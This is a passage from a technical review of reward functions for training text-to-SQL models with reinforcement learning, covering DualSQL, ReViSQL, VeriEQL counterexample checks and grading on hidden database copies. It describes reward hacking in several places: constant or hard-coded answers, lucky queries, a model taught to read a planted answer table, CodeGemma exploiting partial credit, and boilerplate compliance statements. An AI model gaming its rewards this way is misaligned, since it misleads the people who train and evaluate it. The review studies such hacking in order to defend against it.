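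Column order alone doesn't easily explain why only the smaller models gain. The two untrained models have the same EX on Spider, yet their REX differs by more than five points. The paper doesn't explain this, but the 4-billion-parameter models may swap columns more often, or the grading may have differed in some way.

### One database and one gold query

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REX is still only a proxy for equivalence. It runs both queries on a single database, so on the original shop's data it gives full marks to a query that counts orders instead of buyers, and to `SELECT 3`.

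Rai and colleagues used deliberately faulty queries to test how many errors a strict comparison alone would catch, with a rule much like REX. A set comparison accepted all 203 queries that omitted a needed `DISTINCT`, while the strict comparison accepted 28.6% of them. Queries with the other 12 kinds of mistake passed equally often under both, so the share of all faulty queries that earned full marks fell only from 37.5% to 29.5%.

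REX also depends on the gold query being correct, and its strictness makes some annotation errors more harmful. Suppose the question is which cities the shop's customers live in, and the annotator forgot `DISTINCT`, so the gold result is Lisbon, Porto, Lisbon. A model that returns each city once passes under BIRD's comparator but fails under REX, so training on REX would teach it to repeat Lisbon.

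The search for faulty training questions would probably have missed this one, because Chen and colleagues examined by hand only the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 32 times in a row. Under a set comparison, Gemini would have passed with or without `DISTINCT`, and under REX, leaving the word out just once would have been enough to keep the question out of the manual check.

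## ReViSQL and false positive rewards

DualSQL's stricter comparator leaves two weaknesses in the reward. The gold query may be wrong, and a wrong query may match it by luck. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, tried to fix both. They had experts correct about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, with a reward that falls when a checking program finds a database on which the model's query and the gold query disagree. They report that the trained model reaches human-level accuracy. The evidence for the corrected data is strong, while the evidence for the checker is much thinner. (The paper's first version called the data BIRD-Verified and used a Qwen model, so summaries of that version give different figures.)

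### Correcting the training data

An AI reviewer wrote a report on each item. A SQL expert examined the item before reading the report and drafted a correction, which a second expert checked. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first drafts, and some items took four rounds. The experts also dropped 1.5% of the items because the database didn't contain the answer to the question. For example, one question was how many products were discontinued, but the database doesn't record whether a product is still on sale.

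At least one error appeared in 61.1% of the items. The gold query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the evidence in 18.2%. Some gold queries included players with no recorded weight when calculating the range of basketball players' body mass index. Others returned only one of several tied films. In one item, the threshold was "at least 200 movies" in the question but more than 200 in the evidence.

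The AI reviewer was right about 90.6% of the errors it flagged (its precision), but it found only 24.5% of the roughly 1,500 faulty items (its recall). A team relying on it alone would have put the error rate near 15%. Recall must have been higher in the earlier audit of Mini-Dev, because at 24.5% the 228 errors confirmed there would imply about 930 faulty items in a set of 498. But the same four researchers made the corrected test sets used below, partly with an AI reviewer, so some errors probably remain in them.

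The experts also rewrote questions whose gold query returned no rows, since `SELECT 1 WHERE False` would earn full marks on them. An agent with a query tool can recognise these questions because its trial queries keep returning no rows, and training would then reinforce giving up when that happens. Some of these questions had remained in the training set despite BIRD's own check for empty answers. Zhu and colleagues changed the filters until each gold query returned at least one row.

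### Training on corrected and uncorrected data

The two test sets contain the same 498 Mini-Dev questions. Arcwise-Plat-SQL corrects only the gold queries, while Arcwise-Plat-Full also corrects the questions and evidence. The table gives accuracy with a single answer per question, calculated from the differences Zhu and colleagues report and rounded to whole points.

| Training of Kimi-K2.6 | Only gold queries corrected (%) | Everything corrected (%) |
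|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 85 |
| Original BIRD training set, shaped reward | 74 | 80 |
| BIRD-Platinum (the corrected items), execution reward | 89 | 90 |
| BIRD-Platinum, shaped reward | 91 | 94 |

With the shaped reward, which adds extra checks, a model trained on BIRD-Platinum scores about 17 points higher on the first test set and about 14 points higher on the second than one trained on the original data. The original set has 3.8 times as many questions, but training on it made the model worse.

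This seems to contradict the earlier results for 7-billion-parameter models, which gained more than ten points from training on BIRD. Those models started with much lower scores and had more SQL to learn. Their developers also tested them on uncorrected questions, where a model gains points by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Kimi-K2.6 already wrote good SQL, so training on a faulty gold query could easily make its SQL worse.

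The clearest example is `DISTINCT`, which a model trained on uncorrected data used correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that required it. The paper doesn't give the same count for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of this failure came from training. The result is consistent with the smaller experiment Kang described, in which a model trained on faulty annotations learned to leave out `DISTINCT`.

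Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B, another open model, on both datasets with a reward based only on the comparison of results. The corrected data gave scores 16.1 and 11.0 points higher on the two test sets, which rules out the shaped reward as the main cause of the damage in the second row of the table. The shaped reward may account for some of it, because it penalises a query for differing from the gold query even when the gold query is wrong.

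Another concern is that the same people corrected the training and test questions. They had to decide how to treat ties, duplicates and missing values, and a model trained on BIRD-Platinum learns their decisions. That would help it on the test set, just as fine-tuned models benefit from learning BIRD's original conventions. But the Qwen model also gained 11.8 points on the SQLite questions of Spider 2.0 and 14.0 points on its Snowflake version, which the team had not corrected for this test. Shared conventions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

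### How VeriEQL looks for a counterexample

A wrong query can still return the same result as a corrected gold query by luck. To catch these matches, Zhu and colleagues used *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a program that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. The program turns this search into equations and conditions that an existing solver can handle.

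To compare the query that counts orders with the one that counts distinct buyers, VeriEQL could allow each table at most two rows. It fills the tables with unknowns instead of values, so the two orders might have customer ids $c_1$ and $c_2$. Either row may be absent. VeriEQL then adds the schema's rules as conditions. Here, order ids must differ, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ must each be the id of a customer in the other table.

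Next it works out both results in terms of the unknowns. If both orders exist, the first query returns 2, while the second returns 1 if $c_1 = c_2$ and 2 otherwise. Finally, it asks the solver for values that satisfy

$$\Phi = \Phi_C \wedge \Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \wedge \neg\Phi_{=}$$

where $\Phi_C$ contains the schema's rules, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ describe what the two queries return, and $\Phi_{=}$ means that the results are equal. One solution is a shop with a single customer who has placed two orders. The first query returns 2 on it and the second returns 1, so they are not equivalent.

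If no values satisfy the formula, the queries agree on every database of that size, though they may still disagree on a larger one. For example, if a database can hold at most two orders, a query for customers with at least three orders and a query for those with at least four both return nothing, so VeriEQL would find no difference between them. Such cases seem to be fairly rare in practice. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used an extended VeriEQL to check answers to BIRD's development questions. It found many more differences with a limit of two rows per table than with a limit of one, but few more beyond three.

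VeriEQL can also fail to give a result, either because it doesn't support a SQL feature in the queries, such as functions that rank rows within a group, or because the search takes too long. It gave a result for 77% of the 24,455 query pairs that He and colleagues tested.

### A third of the rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6 for 300 steps with an ordinary execution reward, then ran VeriEQL on the queries that earned the reward, with limits of two rows per table and 30 seconds per query pair. VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the rewarded queries on average. The rate ranged from 28.8% to 38.4% across stages of training and didn't fall as the model improved.

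One of these queries was supposed to find the average value of a customer's orders. The gold query adds up the items in each order and averages the totals. The model's query leaves out the grouping by order, so it averages the prices of individual items. On the training database every order by this customer contains a single item, and the two averages are the same. Suppose that the customer has spent 10 on one order and 30 on another:

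| Items in the two orders | Average order total (gold) | Average item price (model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10; 30 | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 |
| 5 and 5; 30 | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 | (5 + 5 + 30) / 3 = 13.33 |

Splitting the first order into two items changes the result of the model's query, although the correct answer is still 20. The query is clearly wrong, but it earns the full execution reward.

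VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the rewarded queries, but a refuted query isn't always a wrong answer to the question. The figure therefore doesn't show that a third of all rewards went to queries like this, which would be a serious problem for execution rewards.

### Whether the counterexamples are realistic

The databases that VeriEQL builds do not resemble real ones. In an example from Klopfenstein and colleagues, the question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The counterexample has one patient, born on 1 January 1000, with one laboratory result, "+-". The gold query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the condition excludes only results of "-" and wrongly keeps this patient. The same mistake would matter in a real hospital's database that contained "+-" results.

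Other counterexamples may depend on data that could never occur. If the bookshop sold only one item per order, the average item price would always equal the average order total. VeriEQL can account for such a rule only if the schema declares it, and Zhu and colleagues read the schema automatically from the database file. Rai and colleagues tested on copies that keep the business rules and found that only 5% to 8% of passing rollouts were lucky. They used synthetic questions and a much smaller model, so the comparison is loose.

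Duplicate rows are another source of doubtful refutations. BIRD compares results as sets, while the published VeriEQL counts repeated rows and also compares row order when a query sorts its result. A query that lists a customer twice when the gold query lists them once can therefore pass under BIRD's rule and fail under VeriEQL's. Zhu and colleagues don't mention changing this behaviour. Unless they did, some of the 32.8% are queries whose results differ from the gold query's only in repeated rows.

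The solver can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues reduced every column to either a whole number or text, so dates are treated as text. One query might select examinations from 1995 by extracting the year, and another by checking that the date lies between 1 January and 31 December 1995. If the solver has no description of how to extract a year, it could produce a false counterexample: a date that counts as 1995 for the first query but not for the second. Klopfenstein and colleagues added proper dates to VeriEQL, then ran every counterexample in SQLite and found that between 4% and 7% were still false. The ReViSQL paper describes no such test.

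Their study gives the best independent estimate. It covers ten published systems, compares results as sets and counts only counterexamples that worked in SQLite. The published scores imply that, for each system, the checker refuted 14% to 19% of the answers that had passed on BIRD's database. That is about half the rate in ReViSQL. Differences in method could explain the gap, but a model still in training may also write more queries that pass by luck than a finished system does.

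Klopfenstein and colleagues then looked at 50 refuted answers from one system. Only 26% were mistakes by the system, 10% came from ambiguous questions, and more than half came from faulty gold queries. On another 36 questions, all ten systems had passed and then been refuted, and the gold query was faulty in 31 of them. A reward based on VeriEQL and BIRD's original gold queries would therefore mostly penalise models for correct answers.

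Correcting the gold queries first should remove most of that problem, but perhaps not all of it. BIRD-Platinum's final automatic test sent back any corrected query that returned the same result as the original, so a gold query that was wrong but returned the right result on BIRD's own data could have stayed uncorrected. An execution reward would not detect the error, but VeriEQL would refute every correct answer to that question.

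The flat rate over 300 steps doesn't settle the matter either. The execution reward doesn't discourage lucky queries or refutations caused by duplicates or the treatment of dates, so both would persist.

### Answers that ignore the evidence

Zhu and colleagues also read 33 questions that a model trained on execution rewards had failed, and judged that it had ignored the evidence in eight of them (24%). For example, one question was what percentage of a source's recipes are sodium-free. The evidence defines this as sodium equal to 0, but the model counted every recipe with less than 5, probably because of something it learned about food in pretraining.

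ReViSQL argues that a reward based only on the result can't fix this. That is overstated, since a query that uses the wrong threshold and gets the wrong percentage already earns 0. The reward fails only when the wrong threshold doesn't change the result, for instance because no recipe in the data has a sodium value between 0 and 5.

To fix this, they make the model state, by its second turn, what each piece of evidence requires of the query, and confirm next to its final answer that the query meets each requirement. The model loses 0.1 if the statement is missing and another 0.1 if the confirmation is missing. If it answers in its first turn, it loses 0.1 only when both are missing.

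A program checks these passages only for their fixed opening words, so a model could keep its reward by writing "all requirements met" every time. There's no sign that this happened, and writing the requirement down may well help the model follow it.

After this change, the model failed 23 questions, one of them because it ignored evidence. The counts are very small, and a difference at least this large between the two groups would occur about 7% of the time even if the change had no effect on the share of such failures. The researchers also made these judgements themselves, and it isn't always obvious whether a model ignored a note or misread it. In a later count, ignored evidence again explained few failures, 3 of the final model's 64.

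### Reducing the reward instead of cancelling it

The shaped reward combines both checks. Its first part is

$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ} \\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL finds no counterexample} \\ 1-\beta & \text{if they match but VeriEQL finds one} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 0.2$. The penalties for missing passages about the evidence come off this amount, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. If VeriEQL runs out of time or can't handle a query, the match keeps its full reward.

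Zhu and colleagues say they reduce the reward instead of cancelling it because VeriEQL can time out or fail to support a query's SQL. But the formula already ignores those cases. A better reason is that VeriEQL sometimes refutes a good query, as the problems with duplicates and dates suggest. A reward of 0.8 still scores that query well above one that returns the wrong result.

The deduction's effect depends on the other rollouts in the group. The table shows the advantage of a query that matches the gold result but that VeriEQL refutes. For simplicity, it uses GRPO's formula and groups of four. The paper uses groups of 16 and CISPO, a GRPO variant that limits updates differently.

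| The other three rollouts | Full reward (1) | Reduced reward (0.8) | No reward (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |
| One unrefuted match, two failures | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| All match and are not refuted | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

When the other three queries in the group fail, reducing the reward has no effect. That helps if VeriEQL was mistaken and the query is the model's only success on a hard question, but if the query matched by luck, training reinforces it as strongly as before. When the other three all match, the small deduction has the same effect as removing the whole reward, as would any other $\beta$ above 0. A correct query that VeriEQL refutes by mistake then gets the strongest penalty in the group. The method therefore penalizes refuted queries less on hard questions than on easy ones, which Zhu and colleagues don't discuss.

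The shaped reward raised accuracy by 2.8 points when only the gold queries were corrected and by 3.8 points when everything was corrected. These gains are about 14 and 19 questions, or 24.6% and 38.0% of the remaining errors. However, the model with the shaped reward also had a different prompt, which asked for the passages about the evidence. No run used VeriEQL without the evidence penalties, or the new prompt with neither, so the evidence part could account for most or all of the improvement.

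The test scores couldn't show much of VeriEQL's benefit because they are based on comparing results as sets on one database. A model that replaced all its wrong queries that happened to return the right results with correct ones would score the same on those questions. A more direct test would be to run VeriEQL on both trained models' answers and see whether the share of refuted matches had fallen from 32.8%, but the paper doesn't report one.

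### The claim of human-level accuracy

With a single answer per question, the final model scores 93.8% on the fully corrected questions and 91.4% when only the gold queries are corrected. When it writes 16 answers and takes the most common result, it scores about 94% on the first set and 93.0% on the second. The human score on BIRD is 92.96%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that their system is the first to match it.

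The human and model scores come from different tests. The human score of 92.96% counts annotators' first answers to BIRD's 1,789 hidden test questions, graded against the original gold queries. The model answered 498 development questions, graded against corrected gold queries, and needed a vote among 16 answers to pass the human score on one of the two sets. Nobody has tested people on the corrected questions.

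It isn't clear which side this favours. Clearer questions would probably help people as well as models, but the annotators would lose points for the habits that the correctors removed. In the version that keeps the original questions, the correctors changed 80 of the 498 gold queries, or 16.1%. If each change altered the result, the annotators' final answers would score only 84%, nine points below the model with its vote. By the correctors' standard, the model may therefore be better than the people who wrote the benchmark. No score measures how it compares with the experts who corrected the benchmark.

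The statistical argument is also weaker than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues found that their model was not significantly worse than the human score of 92.96%, but with 498 questions, any system that scored about 91% or more would pass the same test. The 95% confidence interval for the 93.0% result runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 2.6 points below the human score to 1.9 points above it. The lead over other systems is much clearer. The best open-source rival, OpenSearch-SQL running on GPT-5.2, scored 88.2% on the fully corrected questions and 82.9% when only the gold queries were corrected.

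Two of the researchers examined the most common wrong answer in each of the 64 failures across both test sets. They attributed 44 to ambiguous questions. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean the city or the county, and a lap time could be returned in minutes and seconds or in milliseconds. Accepting all those answers would raise the model's accuracy to about 98%, but a fair comparison would require grading human answers and rival systems just as leniently. Of the 20 real mistakes, 12 came from misreading the schema or the data, mostly by leaving out a filter, such as the one that separates schools from school districts. The 64 failures don't include lucky answers, because the benchmark had already counted those as correct.

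## Grading on hidden copies of the database

VeriEQL builds a new database for each query it checks, often with data that no real business would record. Rai and colleagues instead prepare two or three altered copies of the training database in advance. The agent explores only the original, and the grader runs the agent's final query on both the original and the hidden copies. In an audit with deliberately wrong queries, grading on the hidden copies rejected nearly all attempts to exploit the reward and cut the share of buggy queries that earned full marks by 43%. But training a model with the new reward did not make the model more accurate.

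### One edit per copy

The databases describe an invented retailer, with eight tables including customers, orders, payments and refunds. Each copy has one edit to the rows the question is about, such as the grocery orders of 2025. The edited copy still satisfies the business rules, unlike Spider's random test databases.

Some edits to the database change the right answer, so a query with the old answer hard-coded fails. Others keep the right answer but add rows that only a query with a particular bug would count.

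| Edit | Right answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Add new customers with orders | changes | answers or row ids written into the query |
| Give an existing customer another order | stays the same | counting orders instead of customers |
| Split a payment into two instalments | stays the same | joins that count a row twice |
| Add cancelled orders | stays the same | a missing filter on order status |
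| Add an outdated record of a customer's tier | stays the same | using an old record instead of the latest |

Let $C_k$ be 1 if the agent's query and the gold query return matching results on database $k$, and 0 otherwise. Database 0 is the original and the $K$ others are copies. The ordinary execution reward is $C_0$. The hidden-copy reward has a strict form and a mean form:

$$R_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{k=0}^{K} C_k, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = C_0 \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

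The strict form gives a reward of 1 only if the results match on every database. The mean form gives a reward equal to the share of copies on which they match, or 0 if the query fails on the original.

Take the agent that counted grocery orders instead of customers. The paper's copy, Copy 1 in the table, adds two customers who placed five orders between them. Suppose a second copy removes three of the original buyers:

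| Query | Original | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Execution reward | Strict | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct buyers (gold) | 10 | 12 | 7 | | | |
| Count orders | 10 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| `SELECT 10` | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues used the strict form for their audit but the mean form for their main training runs. As in ReViSQL, GRPO cancels the deduction if every other rollout in the group gets zero reward.

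### An audit with deliberately wrong queries

Before training, the team tested the reward on a fixed set of queries for 1,302 questions. The set included 1,814 queries that each contained one of 13 realistic mistakes, 2,839 built to exploit the reward, and 2,847 correct ones. The strict comparator works much like DualSQL's REX.

| Comparator | Databases | Buggy queries with full pay | Exploits with full pay | Correct queries rejected |
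|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set match, as in BIRD | original | 37.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Strict match | original | 29.5% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Set match | original and copies | 27.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Strict match | original and copies | 16.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

The strict comparator alone lowers the rate at which buggy queries are rewarded by 8.0 points, and the hidden copies alone lower it by 10.3. Together they lower it by 20.7, more than the sum of the two, because some bugs are caught only when both are used. For example, a query that omits `DISTINCT` from a list of buyers fails only if a copy contains a repeat buyer and the comparator counts duplicates.

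The drop from 29.5% to 16.8% missed the team's preset target of halving the rate. For each question, the audit used one randomly chosen copy that changes the answer and one that keeps it. If a query ignores refunds and the random copy adds an order, grading won't expose the bug. Of the queries that ignored refunds, 37.7% still got full reward, compared with 54.5% when graded on the original database alone. When the team chose copies to catch known bugs, only 1.5% of buggy queries got full reward, but a developer wouldn't know a model's future mistakes this well.

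Rai and colleagues wrote a second generator that makes changes not aimed at particular bugs, such as copying a quarter of the customers under new ids. With its copies, 17.2% of buggy queries got full reward, so the method doesn't depend on edits written for each bug, though the copies must vary the right part of the data. Neither kind of copy caught many queries with wrong date limits until the team added one with orders moved to the start and end of the year, which lowered the share of date bugs that got full reward from 92.1% to 32.9%.

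The ordinary reward accepted 54.1% of the exploits, but this figure understates how weak it is. Of the 2,839 exploits, 1,302 return the right answer as a constant, 235 use fixed ids to select the rows behind the answer, and 1,302 return nothing. Those that return nothing could never match, because the team had excluded questions with empty answers. All the others received full reward on the original database. On the copies, every constant failed, but 54 of the 235 queries with fixed ids still passed because the copy's answer involved the same ids.

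The grading rejected no correct queries, but this is less impressive than it looks because the team had filtered the questions. The team kept a question only if its gold query agreed with a separately written program and with every alternative correct query, and it removed questions where a tie could change the result. If, as seems likely, the 2,847 correct queries are these gold queries and alternatives, almost none could have failed. Spider and BIRD contain ties, ambiguous questions and wrong gold queries, so grading on hidden copies of their databases would reject some correct answers, as Spider's test suites do.

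Rai and colleagues also found and reported a flaw in the SQL reward of *AgentTune* (2026), a public library for training tool-using agents. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

### Why a larger database isn't enough

Buggy queries match the gold result less often as the database grows, because a larger database is more likely to contain rows that expose the bug. The match rate is 29.2% with 50 customers, 0.8% with 500, and 0.24% with 5,000. For example, suppose a query should count buyers but counts orders instead, and each buyer has a 5% chance of placing a second order. The query gives the right answer only if nobody ordered twice, which has a 60% chance of happening with ten buyers and a 0.6% chance with a hundred.

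Grading on a single database of 150 customers, about as large as the original and two copies combined, gives full reward to only 7.8% of buggy queries. That is less than half the rate with randomly chosen hidden copies. One larger database therefore caught more unintentional mistakes than several smaller ones of about the same total size.

But a larger database does not prevent hard-coded answers. An agent can read the answer from a database of 5,000 customers as easily as from one of 50 and submit it as a constant. On the 150-customer database, every exploit that used a constant or fixed ids still earned full reward. A constant fails only on a database where the right answer is different, and the agent must not be able to see that database.

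Even in a large database, only a handful of rows may matter to a particular question, such as one about a single city in a single year. This may be why lucky queries remain common on BIRD despite its large databases.

### Three training runs for each reward

Rai and colleagues then trained Tiny Aya Global, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, to see whether the cleaner reward produced a better agent. The model first imitated 353 scripted examples, then trained with GRPO for 60 steps, each with four questions and six rollouts per question. One version received the ordinary execution reward with the strict comparator, and the other the mean hidden-copy reward. The team trained each version three times with different random seeds.

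The test had 331 questions of types that didn't occur in training, and the model answered each one eight times. An answer counted as verified only if it matched on the original database and on four copies from the second generator. Before GRPO, the model had a verified accuracy of 9.4%.

| Seed | Ordinary reward | Hidden-copy reward | Difference | Difference on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
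| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

Averaged over the three seeds, the agent trained with the hidden-copy reward was the less accurate one, and it scored slightly below the model's starting point. But the sign of the difference varies by seed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −13.7 to +7.3 points, so the results are compatible with a large loss or a large gain.

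A single training run would have made the result look much more conclusive than it is. The interval for seed 2 alone is −10.0 to −4.6, but that reflects only the choice of test questions, not the randomness of training. DualSQL's 0.4-point gain in execution accuracy could easily have come from the seed too. Results may vary less between seeds when a larger model is trained for longer, but nobody has measured this for DualSQL.

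With differences this variable, the team would have needed about 18 pairs of runs to reliably detect a true difference of three points, according to a standard calculation. Each pair cost about $5 in computing time, so the team could have run all 18 for less than $100.

On Spider, the hidden-copy agents scored 29.3% on test-suite accuracy, and the agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 27.8%. This gain of 1.6 points (before rounding) is also within the noise between seeds, with an interval from −3.2 to +6.4, and the team hadn't planned the test beforehand. The model scored 29.1% before GRPO, so most of the gap comes from the ordinary reward making it worse.

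For every seed, the differences on the retail questions and on Spider have opposite signs. The runs that learned most about the retailer may have lost some general SQL skill, but three seeds are too few to tell.

### Why the rewards trained similar agents

Rai and colleagues attribute this result to how rarely the two rewards disagreed. In training, 84% to 88% of rollouts matched the gold result on the original database, and only 5% to 8% of these were lucky, so the rewards differed on about 5% to 7% of rollouts. When the two rewards agree on every rollout in a group, GRPO makes the same update with either one. This is a practical case of the reward blindness argument by Nair and colleagues.

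The training questions were also too easy for the model to learn much from them. If all six rollouts for a question succeed, every advantage is zero. In one of the hidden-copy runs, only 28 of the 240 groups had unequal rewards, and 26 of those would also have had unequal rewards under the ordinary reward. Since so few groups contributed to the updates, it isn't surprising that the results varied by seed.

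To get more disagreement between the two rewards, the team trained another pair of agents on 36 hard questions, this time with the strict form. Before GRPO, 89% of the model's passing answers on these questions were lucky. Under the ordinary reward, the share of all rollouts that were lucky rose from 58.8% to 72.9%, while under the hidden-copy reward it stayed at about 53%. In the easier main runs, this share had fallen under both rewards.

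Lucky queries grew on the hard questions because there was little else to reward. Take a group with four lucky queries and two failures. The ordinary reward gives each lucky query an advantage of +0.71 and each failure −1.41, so the model learns to write more lucky queries. The strict hidden-copy reward gives all six rollouts 0 and teaches nothing. If one of the failures is replaced with a correct query, the advantages are:

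| Rollout | Ordinary reward | Strict hidden-copy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct query | +0.45 | +2.24 |
| Each of four lucky queries | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Failure | −2.24 | −0.45 |

Grading on hidden copies can therefore train a model away from lucky queries only if the model sometimes writes a correct one. That probably explains why the share of lucky queries stopped rising but didn't fall.

The results on the hard questions also cast doubt on the team's explanation of the main result, which was that the cleaner reward failed to help because the two rewards rarely disagreed. On the hard questions, the rewards disagreed on more than half of the rollouts, yet verified accuracy was 6.3% with hidden copies and 7.1% without, both below the starting 9.4%. Rare disagreement therefore can't be the whole reason, although this is a single pair of runs on only 36 questions.

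The test may be part of the reason. Of its 331 questions, 214 require the agent to ignore superseded records, and no training question covered the mistake of including them. Grading on the test copies also misses many errors. In a separate check, it caught only 54 of 103 buggy queries that had passed on the original database, so even an answer that counts as verified may be wrong.

### Exploits that never appeared

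The hidden copies are best at catching exploits, but this agent doesn't seem to have tried any. Rai and colleagues read 48 of its wrong test answers, 18 of them lucky, and found only ordinary mistakes. The most common was using the order date instead of the payment date. Even with none found in 48, exploits could still make up as much as about 6% of the agent's wrong answers. The agent was also weak. Cohere's much larger Command A got 81.0% of the test questions right without any training on them, and a model that capable might also be better at finding exploits.

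The team tried to provoke one by adding a table called `saved_reports` to every database. It contained the original database's answers to half of the questions. The copies contained the same table, which was now outdated. The model never used the table, so the team taught it to do so by adding examples to the imitation data. The model then read the table in 16.9% of test answers.

GRPO removed most of this behavior even under the ordinary reward, where it fell to 2.1%, compared with 1.5% under the hidden-copy reward. Under the ordinary reward, rollouts that read the table averaged 0.65 and other rollouts averaged 0.88, so training favored honest attempts. An exploit is more likely to spread on questions the model can't solve, because honest attempts at those earn almost no reward.

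Partial credit raises the reward for wrong answers. When Rai and colleagues scored their buggy queries with partial credit, the average reward was 0.65 to 0.66, compared with 0.30 for the strict comparison on one database. They didn't train a model with these rewards.

Kulkarni and Srikumar trained with partial credit, and one of their models, CodeGemma, learned to exploit it. When asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, it wrote a query that returned all her medals, with every city, tournament and format. This scored 101 points, the most their reward gives for an inexact answer, and the model learned to reuse the query with other athletes' names. Grading on hidden copies alone wouldn't stop this, because the overlong result would contain the right city on every copy.

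### Test databases written by language models

Rai and colleagues wrote their edits by hand for one retailer's schema, and another schema would need new ones. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses a language model to write a small test database for each question. The model receives the question, the schema and any evidence, but not the gold query.

It first picks the tables and columns that the question might need, combining the choices from three attempts and adding a few related columns. It then fills them with rows, including difficult cases. Finally, a critic, also a language model, scores the data on criteria such as variety and valid keys, and sends it back with comments if the average is below 8 out of 10. For a question about the circuit of the most recent Formula 1 race, it produced two tables with 15 races and five circuits, in a file of 20 kilobytes, compared with about 22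 megabytes for the original database.

Grading still requires the gold query. A system's answer passes only if it matches the gold result on both the original and the new database. Scores fell on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Systems tested | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 5 | 5.5 to 9.1 |
| Spider | 4 | 2.4 to 6.1 |
| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions | 2 | 3.0 to 14.1 |

Habibollah and Rafiei attribute the drops to errors that the original data had hidden, but some of the rejected answers may have been correct. On 84 of 500 BIRD questions, the gold query returned nothing on the new database. In 40 cases the model had left out a table or column that the gold query used. One question asks for the cards in a certain set, and both the card table and a table of translations have a column for the set. The new database had that column only in the card table, so the gold query, which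 uses the translations, found no cards. A reasonable query on the card table would have found them and been marked wrong. The paper doesn't report how many rejected answers were correct.

The other 44 cases involved values in the wrong form, such as "Prague 1" instead of "Prague". Habibollah and Rafiei blame 17 of them on BIRD. For example, one question and its evidence use "cryokinesis", while the gold query looks for "Cryokinesis". Because the new data come from the question, an empty result from the gold query can point to a faulty or unclear benchmark item. Data built around the gold query would tend to hide such a mismatch.

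Having a language model make up a small database and judge the queries on it seems riskier. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested a method of this kind on queries that call AI functions. The method rejected every wrong query but also about 32% of the correct ones, so using it as a reward would often penalize correct queries.

In a company, the right answer can also change because someone redefines a term. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a January sale refunded in February. One definition subtracts the refund from February's revenue and another from January's. If the current data contain no such refund, a query written for the old definition still appears to satisfy the new one. In 63 of 144 cases where a query broke the requested definition, it still returned the right number on the current data. Eight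 small test ledgers, chosen to cover the rules in the definition, exposed 137 of the 144. This method needs no gold query because a program that applies the approved definition supplies the right answers, but someone has to write the definition precisely enough for a program to apply it.

Grading on databases prepared in advance takes little processor time. Rai and colleagues' copies add about a millisecond per rollout, or under seven minutes for a run with 400,000 grades. At its average speed, SQLWitness, the tool by An and Rigger, would need about 13 hours on one processor to search for a new counterexample to each query. But its search can target a mistake that nobody anticipated. Like VeriEQL, it uses only the rules declared in the schema, so it may also reject a query because of data that could never occur.

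Developers could combine the two approaches by saving the counterexample databases from such searches and using them as hidden copies in later training. Klopfenstein and colleagues ran each of ten systems' answers on counterexamples found for the other systems, and accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 1.0 points. A database saved from one system's search can therefore reveal mistakes that the search missed in another system's query.
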